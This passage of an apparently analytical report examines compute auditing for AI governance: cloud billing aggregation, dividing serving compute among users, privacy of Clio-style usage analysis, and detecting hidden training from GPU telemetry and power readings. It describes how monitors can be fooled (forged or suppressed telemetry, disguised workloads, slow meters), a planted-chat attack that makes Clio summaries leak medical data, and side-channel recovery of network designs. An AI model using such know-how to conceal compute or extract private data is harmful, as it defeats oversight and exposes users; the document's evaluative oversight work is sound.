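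The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it lacked the power to regulate rented access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting to Chinese companies through third countries.

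### Privacy, burden and competitiveness

Heim and Egan argue that controls at this level "do not necessitate privacy trade-offs" because providers already collect usage data for billing. Their argument holds for collecting the data, but disclosing it to a government does require a privacy trade-off.

A better reply, from Heim and colleagues, is that their scheme concerns a few large corporations, while European data protection law mainly protects individuals. But checking a corporation means collecting details about its directors and owners, who are individuals. The reply also depends on a high threshold, and the identity checks in the 2024 proposal had no threshold.

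Under their most useful safeguard, a provider would keep the records and report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Most customers' usage records would then never leave the provider, but the government would have to trust the provider's judgement.

Reporting across borders is harder to defend. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report a customer to the customer's own government, which would pass on some of the information.

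Heim and Egan cite an estimate that customer checks in banking cost $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. They argue that checks on compute customers would be less of a burden, because banks must check everyone, while a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would affect only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. That argument does not apply to the 2026 rule. Renting 750 H100s for 90 days costs only about $8 million at the same $5 per chip-hour, and a data center must ask about a customer's ownership before it can know whether the limit applies.

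The last objection is that customers will go elsewhere. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said in 2024 that reporting foreign use could deter international collaboration. Heim and Egan shared some of this concern and opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it would push demand towards less regulated countries. They also noted that a provider can cut off rented access at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip. To address customers moving abroad, they proposed that other countries adopt the same checks.

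The 2026 rule relies less on other governments' agreement because it applies to American chips in any country. Customers could still turn to data centers that use other chips, and it is too early to know how many will. Suppliers have begun to react. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relays a CNBC report that Nvidia will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

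### Adding up use across providers

A bill puts an upper bound only on the compute a customer used with one provider, and large developers commonly rent from several. Suppose the invented developer also rented 500,000 chip-hours from a second company. At 40% utilization, the first provider would estimate a budget of 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second 7.2 × 10²³. Training can span sites, as the American weapons laboratories showed, so the upper bound on the developer's largest run is the sum of the two budgets, about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which neither provider can calculate alone.

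Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe what providers would need to detect structuring, a banking term for splitting up transactions to stay below a reporting limit, here applied to compute. The paper assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that each records the use of its chips and verifies its customers' identities, and that they report large workloads and their owners to one another or to a central body. Providers already do most of the recording, but only some of the reporting. The paper includes no trial on real providers' records, so its conclusion that detection is likely feasible depends on these assumptions.

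Working out how much compute a customer used across providers requires both usage and identity records. Identity records show when two providers share a customer, so their usage figures can be grouped, but not how much that customer used. The usage records also need dates to compare the same period and chip types to convert the figures to a common unit.

Matching the identities is the harder part. One developer may hold accounts under several subsidiaries or buy through a reseller, so each record has to be traced to the parent company. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could report customer identifiers instead of legal names. For the totals to be correct, every provider must use the same identifier for the same customer, so someone has to assign the identifiers and keep the list. The identifiers would also protect little privacy at this scale, because so few companies rent 100,000 chips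 that a reader could probably guess which one a code stood for.

If providers shared the pooled records directly, each would learn how much its customers buy from its rivals and when those customers move their business. It could use that information in price negotiations. A provider that also develops models would learn how much compute a competing developer has and whether it is expanding. Heim and Egan warn that such exchanges could raise antitrust problems, as do Heim and colleagues.

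In the other arrangement that Seferis and Fist allow for, providers would report only to a central body. Rivals would not have to learn anything about one another, but the central body would hold records of every large developer's total compute, which would be worth stealing.

Heim and Egan suggest a narrower exchange based on private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. A provider would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere, though that is still commercial information. The basic method finds shared customers but doesn't add up their compute use, so someone would have to follow up each match.

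A government that only wanted to follow trends could ask for less information. Heim and Egan also propose that providers report every six months how much compute they have contracted to each region of the world. Companies would share this information only with the government, which Heim and Egan think could ease antitrust concerns. The totals need not name customers, but they cannot show whether a particular developer has crossed a threshold.

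Even if all cloud companies pooled their billing records, the total would leave out chips that a developer owns and runs itself. Ansari identifies this gap in all monitoring based on billing records. An auditor would have to add the developer's own records to the pooled total before treating it as an upper limit on the compute used in any single run.

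## End users: dividing the compute of a served model

Cloud bills do not identify a chatbot's end users, so only the developer can work out how much compute each of them used. The developer cannot measure this directly, because one chip processes many people's requests at once.

### How requests share a chip

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights from memory. One read can serve many requests, so serving software groups requests into a batch and generates one token for each of them in a single step. Requests join and leave the batch between steps. Before answering a request, the model also has to process the prompt, the text the user sent, but it can process many prompt tokens at once.

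*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much energy batching saves. On an Nvidia H100 running a model with seven billion parameters, generating one token for a single request took 2.66 joules. Generating one token for each of 256 requests in the same step took 9.15 joules, or 0.036 joules per request. In a small batch, most of the energy goes to reading the weights, which the GPU does once for all the requests.

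Reserve capacity is even harder to assign, because no single request causes the hours when chips are idle. Chips that serve live users are idle much of the time, as they were on the academic cluster that Lei and colleagues studied.

### Dividing a batch of two requests

Suppose two requests reach an otherwise empty chip together. The long one contains a 4,000-token report and asks for a summary, which takes 100 tokens. The short one is a 100-token question with a 400-token answer. Each step takes 10 milliseconds, and processing the report adds 100 milliseconds to the first step. The batch needs 400 steps and 4.1 seconds, and the long request leaves after step 100. (The timings are rounded but resemble those that Luo and colleagues measured.)

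| Rule | Long request | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per request | 50% | 50% |
| Tokens, all counted equally | 89% | 11% |
| Tokens, output counted five times | 68% | 32% |
| Chip time | 15% | 85% |

The fivefold weight roughly matches OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, which are higher for output than for input. The chip-time rule assigns each request any extra time it alone caused, plus an equal share of the time for every step it shared. The long request gets 0.1 seconds for the report and half of the one second the two requests shared, for a total of 0.6 seconds. The short request gets the other half-second and the 3 seconds it ran alone, for a total of 3.5 seconds.

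This division matches the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint cost. It charges each participant the cost it adds, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. Alone, the long request would take 1.1 seconds and the short one 4.0. If the long request joined second, it would add only 0.1 seconds; if the short one did, it would add 3.0. The averages are:

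Long request: (1.1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.6 seconds

Short request: (4.0 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 3.5 seconds

In an audit, plain token counts are a reasonable basis for dividing FLOP but a poor one for dividing chip-hours. Passing a token through the model, which is all that serving needs, takes about two of the six operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model does roughly the same arithmetic to read a token as to write one, so the long request did account for about 89% of the FLOP. It used only 15% of the chip time because the chip processes a prompt in bulk but writes the answer token by token.

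### How far token counts miss

In an earlier paper from the same research group, *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the error on real batches. They ran all 255 possible subsets of each batch of eight requests to calculate exact Shapley values. Dividing the energy in proportion to tokens assigned roughly a quarter of each batch's energy to the wrong requests.

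The later paper used 529,513 runs and batches of up to 256 requests. In one batch, a request with 4,157 input tokens and 124 output tokens had a Shapley share of 127 joules, but the price-weighted token rule assigned it 356. The paper's method, StepSplit, divides energy on the same principle as the chip-time rule above. When all requests started together, its total error was 0.4 to 4.3% of the batch's energy, compared with 13 to 61% for token-based division. These errors count each misallocated joule twice, once for the request that should have received it and once for the request that did. The comparison treats the Shapley value as the correct division, which is a choice about fairness that measurement can't confirm.

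Some companies already sell computing this way. Neuralwatt, for example, bills each request for a share of the server's measured energy, in proportion to its share of the tokens being handled at the time. Luo and colleagues put the error of that rule at 20 to 36% for groups of eight.

A request's fair share of compute also depends on the other users' requests in its batch. When Luo and colleagues moved the same 32 requests from a batch of 32 to one of 256, their shares fell to between 29 and 86% of their earlier values. The same prompt can therefore account for more chip time at a quiet hour than at a busy one, so an auditor couldn't check a past figure by sending the prompt again.

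The two papers also treat idle power differently. The earlier one subtracts the power that a chip draws when idle and assigns it to nobody. The later one counts that power while the chip is serving requests, when it makes up 24 to 46% of the energy, but not during the gaps between requests. An audit record could avoid the dispute by listing idle chip-hours on a separate line under the model.

### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

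In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report Google's measurement of the energy its Gemini app uses per prompt in everyday service. They listed every model behind the app, including the small ones that sort and rank prompts, and matched the models to jobs and the jobs to machines. They then added up the machines' energy over a day or more, multiplied it by a factor for cooling and other data-center overhead, and divided each model's total by the number of prompts it had served.

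The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules:

| Part of the total | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Data-center overhead | 0.02 |

Leaving out idle machines and overhead would lower the figure to 0.20. Google also gives a figure of 0.10, which counts only the active chips in the most efficient tenth of its data centers. Most of the difference between 0.24 and 0.10 therefore comes from the other computer parts and the choice of data centers. Idle machines would probably matter more in an audit based on chip-hours, because an idle chip draws less power than a busy one but adds just as many chip-hours.

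The word "median" is misleading here, because Google did not measure individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the prompt at the halfway point. If one model served 60% of all prompts, its average would be the median however much those prompts varied. The method divides each model's energy equally among its prompts, the crudest rule in the two-request example, but it needs only a count of prompts and no user records.

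The median is also the wrong figure for estimating a total. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. Those prompts would normally pull the mean above the median, so multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would probably understate the service's energy use. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, adds that Google never precisely defines a prompt.

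Other figures are similar but less well supported. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain the method. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for large models on H100 servers. The estimate rises to 3.91 watt-hours for queries 15 times longer than usual, as when a model reasons at length before answering.

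TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* still relied on Google's figure in November 2026. It notes that no independent party has verified the data, and that two outside researchers object to Google's comparison of its median with their averages. The figure's age is also a problem, because Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt in the year to May 2025. An auditor who used a fixed conversion from prompts to energy could soon be very wrong.

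### What token counts reveal

Token counts can show a person's habits even without the text of their messages. Suppose one account sends short messages at three in the morning for several weeks, then stops. Another uploads long documents on the last two days of every month. Someone looking at the counts might guess that the first person was sleeping badly and that the second kept a company's books. Either guess could be wrong, but an employer or insurer might still act on it.

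More accurate attribution requires a more revealing record. To divide chip time fairly, the developer must know which requests were in the batch at every step. StepSplit can keep a running total for each request and discard the rest, but its error was about 9% and 11% in two tests with requests arriving over time. Luo and colleagues reduced the error to between 1% and 4% in similar tests by replaying the schedule afterwards, which requires the arrival time and length of every request. A developer that kept those details for each account would have a minute-by-minute history of who used the service.

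### Learning the purpose from the text

Token counts and chip time don't show what people wanted from the model. To find that out, a person or program has to process the conversations, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have used other models to do this.

Anthropic's system, Clio, uses a model to summarize each conversation (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Software groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. The main study covered a million conversations and excluded business customers. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio placed 94% in the right category.

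Clio has four layers of protection. The model that summarizes conversations and the model that describes groups of them are both instructed to omit private details. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any description that contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. However, Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. They considered such guarantees difficult to apply to free text.

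These protections apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final check, and can trace results to individual accounts. A small number of authorized staff may then read conversations the system has flagged.

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sorted messages from a sample of about 1.1 million conversations into categories the researchers had chosen beforehand. Co-author David Deming explains in his newsletter, Fork Lightning, that a model classified one message at a time but could read the ten before it for context. The team checked the model's classifications against human judgement on a public set of conversations.

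The paper states that "no member of the research team ever saw the content of user messages", as quoted in a summary by HBS AI Institute, a Harvard research group. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI removed personal information before messages were classified. Researchers worked in a "data clean room" that allowed only approved queries and showed results only for groups of at least 100 users.

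The most detailed criticism concerns Clio. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) built a local copy and filled it with real public conversations and invented medical ones. They showed that an attacker who already knew a little about a person could add specially written chats that made the published summaries reveal that person's medical history. The attack succeeded in up to about two-thirds of cases, but less often in larger collections. The final model, which should have caught such leaks, was unreliable.

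Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility and described protections it was exploring. In August 2026 it opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers, and reported that independent testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not cover outside researchers who might plant conversations themselves. Nobody has shown the attack working on Anthropic's live system, but an auditor with access to the summaries could pose the same risk as those researchers.

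OpenAI's fixed categories probably leave less room for this attack because the output is a count, not a newly written description. The method still intrudes on users' privacy, since a machine processes every sampled message and users have to trust the company's account of what happens next.

Neither study measures compute. Web and mobile development made up more than 10% of the conversations in Clio's sample, but programming sessions may run much longer than recipe requests. To find programming's share of the compute, Anthropic would have to link each conversation's category to its token count or chip time, which would create a more sensitive record than either alone.

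### Which audit questions need end-user records

Most questions about compute need only totals:

| Audit question | Serving records needed |
|---|---|
| Could a large training run fit in the remaining chip-hours? | Total chip-hours of serving |
| Were the chips declared as serving really serving? | Total tokens for each model, by day |
| How much did the developer use its own models? | Separate totals for internal and outside use |
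| Did one customer use an unusually large share? | Totals for the largest accounts |
| What did people use the model for? | Conversations, or aggregates made from them |

The invented developer from the first section declared 150,000 chip-hours of serving, which at 40% utilization came to 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If its model has 20 billion active parameters, serving takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so the developer should have handled about 5.4 trillion tokens. If it reported only one trillion, the auditor would have reason to ask whether some of the chips had been training a model. Low utilization could also explain the gap, because serving often leaves chips idle. To tell which explanation was right, the auditor would also need measurements of the chips' activity, since individual users' records would not show the difference.

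Records of the largest accounts would mostly be about companies, and the developer could report only accounts above a set size. An ordinary person's chats would fall far below any threshold meant to find industrial use.

An auditor would need the text of conversations only to learn why people used the model. That matters for investigating misuse, but would not change the estimate of how much compute went into training or serving. A compute auditor therefore has no good reason to collect conversations, or token counts for ordinary users.

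## Telling training from other work by hardware readings

An auditor who doubts that chips declared as serving were in fact serving can check measurements of their activity. Three experiments in 2026 tested whether such measurements can identify training without access to code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips report about themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around one chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center.

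### Why training is recognizable

When a model answers a request, data passes through it from input to output, which is called a forward pass. Training repeats a cycle of three stages: a forward pass, a backward pass that calculates how changing each weight would affect the model's error, and a weight update that changes the weights to reduce that error.

Training takes six operations per parameter and serving takes two, because the backward pass, which only training needs, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training on a token therefore uses about three times as much energy as processing it in inference, and that nobody can train a model without using that extra energy.

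High energy use alone doesn't prove that a chip is training, because a chip serving many users also uses a lot of energy. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a simple rule based on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic could separate training from other work. They ran non-training work on an Nvidia H100 in 286 settings, and 101 of them (35%) fell inside the range typical of training. Processing prompts was one of the closest matches. Classifiers therefore have to use changes in the readings over time.

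The weight update, a step that inference lacks, leaves the clearest mark in the traces that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. During an update, the chip reads and rewrites weights but does little arithmetic, so memory speed probably limits how fast the update runs. The current briefly becomes quieter and fluctuates more slowly than in the forward and backward passes.

A large training run also has a regular rhythm, because all its chips compute at once and then exchange results before the next cycle begins. In the published measurements that Kimpson and colleagues draw on, a cycle takes about a second, computing fills 55 to 80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Serving normally has no regular rhythm, because requests join and leave the batch at irregular times.

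### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's monitoring library reports basic measurements for each chip. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once a second: how busy the cores and the memory were, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. Collecting them did not measurably slow the work. Many operators already hold similar data, as Lei and colleagues did for their academic cluster.

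The experiment covered 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other activity, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling. Rahman and Tajdari split the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 summary figures for each, including averages, spreads and measures of repeating patterns. They used some of the runs to fit a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on the rest.

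The classifier labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of real training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training (its false-positive rate). Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy as 30-second ones, so a monitor could report within seconds.

Earlier research had shown that such readings carry information about the workload. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* used 60-second samples of seven readings to distinguish 26 neural-network designs, and its best classifier was 93.0% accurate. All the labeled jobs were training, so the result doesn't show whether the readings can separate training from inference. The same method was only 81.8% accurate on the first minute of each job, possibly because loading and preparing data looks much the same whatever the model. This suggests that samples are more useful when taken after the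 first minute.

An auditor may also encounter a type of chip that was not in the classifier's training data. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier on eight GPU models and tried it on the ninth. Accuracy was above 99% in every case. However, the training data probably included many of the same programs running on the other chips, so the test was a better check on new hardware than on new kinds of work.

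The classifier transferred less well to other GPUs when it learned from only one GPU model. Accuracy stayed above 90% when it learned from one data-center chip and was tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it learned from a consumer chip and was tested on a data-center chip. A regulator should therefore collect examples from a range of data-center chips before relying on a classifier. It would also need examples from Google's TPUs and other accelerators, because all nine GPU models in the experiment came from Nvidia.

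Collecting more detailed readings can slow a job far more. Rahman and Tajdari compare their method with WAVE, a system that uses 24 performance counters to tell families of inference workload apart with 87 to 93% accuracy. They report that WAVE's profiling tool adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, which would stretch a one-hour job to between 13 and 54 hours. No provider could run a commercial service with that overhead. The accuracies of the two systems are not comparable, because the systems perform different tasks.

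The largest gap in the evidence is ordinary commercial serving. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a model answering many users at once, which is what most chips declared as serving would be doing. They also used no more than eight chips at a time, all in one server. They expect large runs to be easier to recognize because of the heavy traffic between chips, but have not yet tested one that spans several servers.

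### A probe on the power cables

Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single Nvidia H200 from the outside with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. They recorded five-second traces at about ten million readings a second. Of the 930 ordinary traces, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work.

The AI traces came from 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Each model used the same batch size in training and inference, so the classifier could not succeed merely by recognizing a bigger model or a heavier load. On models it had not seen, it sorted traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Labeling every trace as training would have been 55% accurate.

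The high sampling rate was mostly unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%, because most of the useful signal lies in fluctuations slower than 20,000 cycles a second. An auditor could probably use cheaper equipment and store much less data.

The inference traces record models reading prompts but not generating answers token by token, and generation can take up most of a chatbot's chip time. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) adds 23.4 hours of recordings that include token generation, but the model was very small, with 168 million parameters.

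Kimpson also replaced the conventional classifier, which learns from examples of both training and permitted work, with a detector that learned only from recordings of the work the operator had declared (reading prompts, generating tokens and idling). The detector flagged anything that looked different, so the auditor does not have to collect an example of every kind of training that an operator might run.

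The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor caught all 188 periods of undeclared training, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results depend on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An auditor would notice that mistake at once. Using the idle recording to set the alarm threshold but not to train the detector was more dangerous. The monitor then missed all 188 periods of AI training and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

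An auditor can catch this error by running known training workloads and checking whether the monitor flags them. The working monitor flagged all of the training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. The check takes little enough effort that a standard could require it regularly, although Kimpson found that it misses some kinds of corrupted recording.

Both probe studies show that the signal is present at the cable. Because they used a single H200, they don't show that a detector fitted to one chip would work on another chip in the same rack.

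### A meter for the whole data center

Fitting a probe to every chip would require a large installation. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter on the building's supply could reveal a large training run by the rhythm of its power draw. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. A single training run accounted for 90% of the AI load in half of the simulations, and serving did in the other half. The remaining 10% was always a mix of small training and fine-tuning jobs, so the detector had to find the large run against a background of smaller ones.

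The frequency of a real training run's cycle drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest, and heat or a congested network can slow the cycle for seconds or hours. A detector that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency soon loses the signal, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

The method divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that gives the highest score:

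score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

The contrast of a frequency is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its strength to the median strength in that frame. Each move to a neighboring frequency subtracts one point from a path's score, so a path can follow a drifting rhythm, but jumping between unrelated peaks adds little to the score. In one example, a recording of serving scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

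Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without the large run would raise a false alarm. At that threshold, the method detected every undisguised training run when the rhythm drifted moderately, and 96% of them at the greatest drift tested. A fixed-frequency detector caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Modest equipment can do this, but a utility meter that reports only once a minute could not record the rhythm.

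The 96% figure depends on how accurate the simulation is. The training part is based on published measurements of power use. Kimpson and colleagues designed the serving part themselves, based on how serving software works, and have not checked it against real recordings. If real serving is more rhythmic than they assumed, false alarms will be more common.

A further simulation included other loads with a similar cycle, such as a repeating non-AI program, a periodic stream of requests and an oscillating power controller. Classifiers based on the power readings labeled each of these as training in at least 97% of cases. Bulk evaluation of a model, which repeats the same operation, could be mislabeled in the same way in a real data center. The method detects a regular schedule, so an auditor needs other evidence to show that the schedule comes from training.

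### Self-reported and external readings

A chip's readings pass through software before they reach an auditor. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone with full control of a server can reset, forge or suppress these readings, and that current GPUs keep no tamper-evident record of how they were used.

This matters when the party being checked supplies the readings. A cloud provider that manages the server collects them itself and has reason to trust them. In a bare-metal rental, the readings are only as reliable as the customer. The same problem arises when a regulator audits a developer that runs its own chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such an audit would need a protected path for reading the counters, a signed channel for sending the readings, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. Their accuracy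 figures assume that all of this is in place.

Monfared and colleagues propose a way to measure a chip's use without the counters. An auditor sends the chip a calculation that takes a known time and measures how long the answer takes to arrive. A late answer suggests that the chip was busy with other work. This shows how heavily someone is using the chip but does not identify the work, and some of the test calculations consume a lot of power.

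An external probe or meter does not rely on the operator's software. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power draw alone puts only a weak limit on how much computing took place. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to require entry to the site and probably continuous monitoring there, and someone would have to protect the probe from tampering. A meter on the building's supply is much easier to install and guard, but its readings cannot link the training to a particular chip or job.

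A practical compromise would be to use a few external meters to check the operator's more detailed readings. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison on a desktop computer, between the power draw the chip reported and the reading from a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the plug, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer. Individual readings were noisier, with a typical error of 38 watts. A check like this could expose crude falsification of the power readings, but it would not verify the other eight readings.

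Deliberate disguise lowers accuracy: Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 95.2% on disguises it had not met before, or 92.2% with the hardest cases included.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of a classifier's alarms that are correct depends on how much of the work is training, so it can differ from the classifier's accuracy. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, accuracy was 98.2% and about 97% of alarms were correct, but training made up more than 60% of the runs. If an auditor searched for undeclared training among thousands of serving jobs, a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct.

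Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. With a recall of 98.9%, the classifier flags about 99 of those 100. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags about 303 of the other 9,900. The auditor receives 402 alarms, and only one in four is right. The same error rates give very different results for other mixtures of work:

| Training jobs among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
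|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

An alarm from a system like this justifies a question to the operator, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

Checking the size of each job first would remove most of the false alarms. Suppose scheduler records show that only 60 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chip-hours to interest the auditor, and that ten of those were training. On average, the classifier would flag all ten and only one or two of the other 50. The provider would hand over readings for only 60 jobs instead of 10,000, so using the coarser scheduler records first makes the audit more accurate and protects more customers.

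The classifier is more dependable for estimating totals. The hypothetical developer from the first section used 150,000 chip-hours for serving and 520,000 for training, if its experiments and fine-tuning count as training. At the same error rates, the classifier would misclassify about 4,600 serving hours as training and miss about 5,700 training hours. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated training total is within 1% of the true one. Real errors depend on the programs involved and might not cancel as closely, but even with no cancellation they would be small compared with the uncertainty about utilization.

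The calculation for 10,000 jobs assumes one verdict per job, but the measured error rates apply to 30-second windows. A ten-hour job contains 1,200 such windows. If 3.06% of them raised false alarms, a serving job of that length would have about 37, and an auditor who investigated every job with at least one flagged window would investigate almost all the long ones. An audit standard therefore has to specify how to combine the window results into a verdict on the job.

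Kimpson and colleagues give one such rule for their five-minute recordings. For each recording, they find *p*, the share of recordings without the large run that score at least as high. They convert it to a factor:

factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

They multiply the factors as the recordings come in and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An unremarkable recording, with *p* = 0.5, has a factor of about 0.7 and lowers the product. One in the top 1% has a factor of 5, so five in a row would give 3,125 and raise an alarm after 25 minutes. The rule is meant to keep the chance of a false alarm to at most one in 1,000, however long the auditor watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

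That guarantee assumes that errors in different recordings are unrelated. But a non-training program that resembles training may do so in every recording, and more recordings would then only make the auditor more confident in the mistake. A second kind of evidence, such as the token totals for a serving job, would help more.

More monitors also produce more false alarms. The single false alarm in Kimpson's 8.8 hours is too little data to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, monitors on 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. Since the chips in a large run work in step, an auditor could disregard an alarm unless the monitors on many chips in the same job raised alarms at the same time. None of these experiments has tested that rule on a large cluster.

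### Which model, whose run and what purpose

Even a correct alarm shows only that training took place. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier counts fine-tuning as training, so a hospital that spends an afternoon adapting a small model to its own records would get the same label as a developer in the third month of training a frontier model. Estimating the size of the run requires other evidence.

A hardware reading doesn't by itself identify who owns the job. If the reading comes from individual chips, the operator can look up the job and its account in the scheduler's log. A reading from the building's power meter can't be matched to a job this way, so if several customers share the data center, it can show at most that one of them is probably training something large.

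The purpose of a training run is even harder to determine from hardware readings. The backward pass and the weight update occur whether a model is learning to predict how proteins fold or to write malware, and none of the three experiments tried to tell such cases apart. An auditor who needs to know the purpose has to ask the developer or examine the model.

It is less certain whether the readings reveal which model is running. The three classifiers do not report it, but the MIT researchers told 26 designs apart using much the same readings, so the raw data can reveal more than the classifier's label. A provider could limit what it discloses by running the classifier itself and sending the auditor one label per job. The auditor would then have to trust the provider's classifier as well as its readings.

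## What hardware readings reveal about models and prompts

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine hardware readings "privacy-preserving" because the monitor never accesses a model's weights, training data or settings. The term covers only what the monitor collects, and the paper reports no experiment testing what someone could later infer from the readings. Using different signals from GPUs, other researchers have recovered the designs of neural networks and, for one common type of language model, much of the text passing through it. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that recovered weights as well.

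These experiments exploit side channels, which are physical or timing effects of a computation that carry information about it.

### Recovering a network's design

A GPU runs a neural network one layer at a time, and each layer takes one or more steps, such as multiplying by the weights. The GPU finishes one step before starting the next, and different steps draw different amounts of current. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of a GPU's power cable and took about 47,000 readings a second. The signal dropped sharply between steps and had a recognizable shape for each type of step.

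A classifier identified the type of step from the readings with 96.8% accuracy. For 40 of the 64 test networks, the recovered sequence of steps was exactly right. Other models then estimated each layer's settings, such as its size, and were 96 to 97% accurate for convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition. Maia and colleagues rebuilt seven well-known image networks this way. They had to train the copies because the sensor had revealed the design but not the weights, and the trained copies performed about as well as the originals.

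The attacker in this experiment could submit inputs of a known size and owned a similar GPU to practice on, but had no access to the target's software. Accuracy depended on the practice hardware, and ranged from 61 to 94% when the classifier had learned only from other GPU models. The method also assumes a fairly simple sequence of layers and cannot handle complicated branching.

The signal depended on the type of operation and the amount of data, but not on the values in the calculation. A recording could therefore show that a network had processed a large batch of images without showing what was in them.

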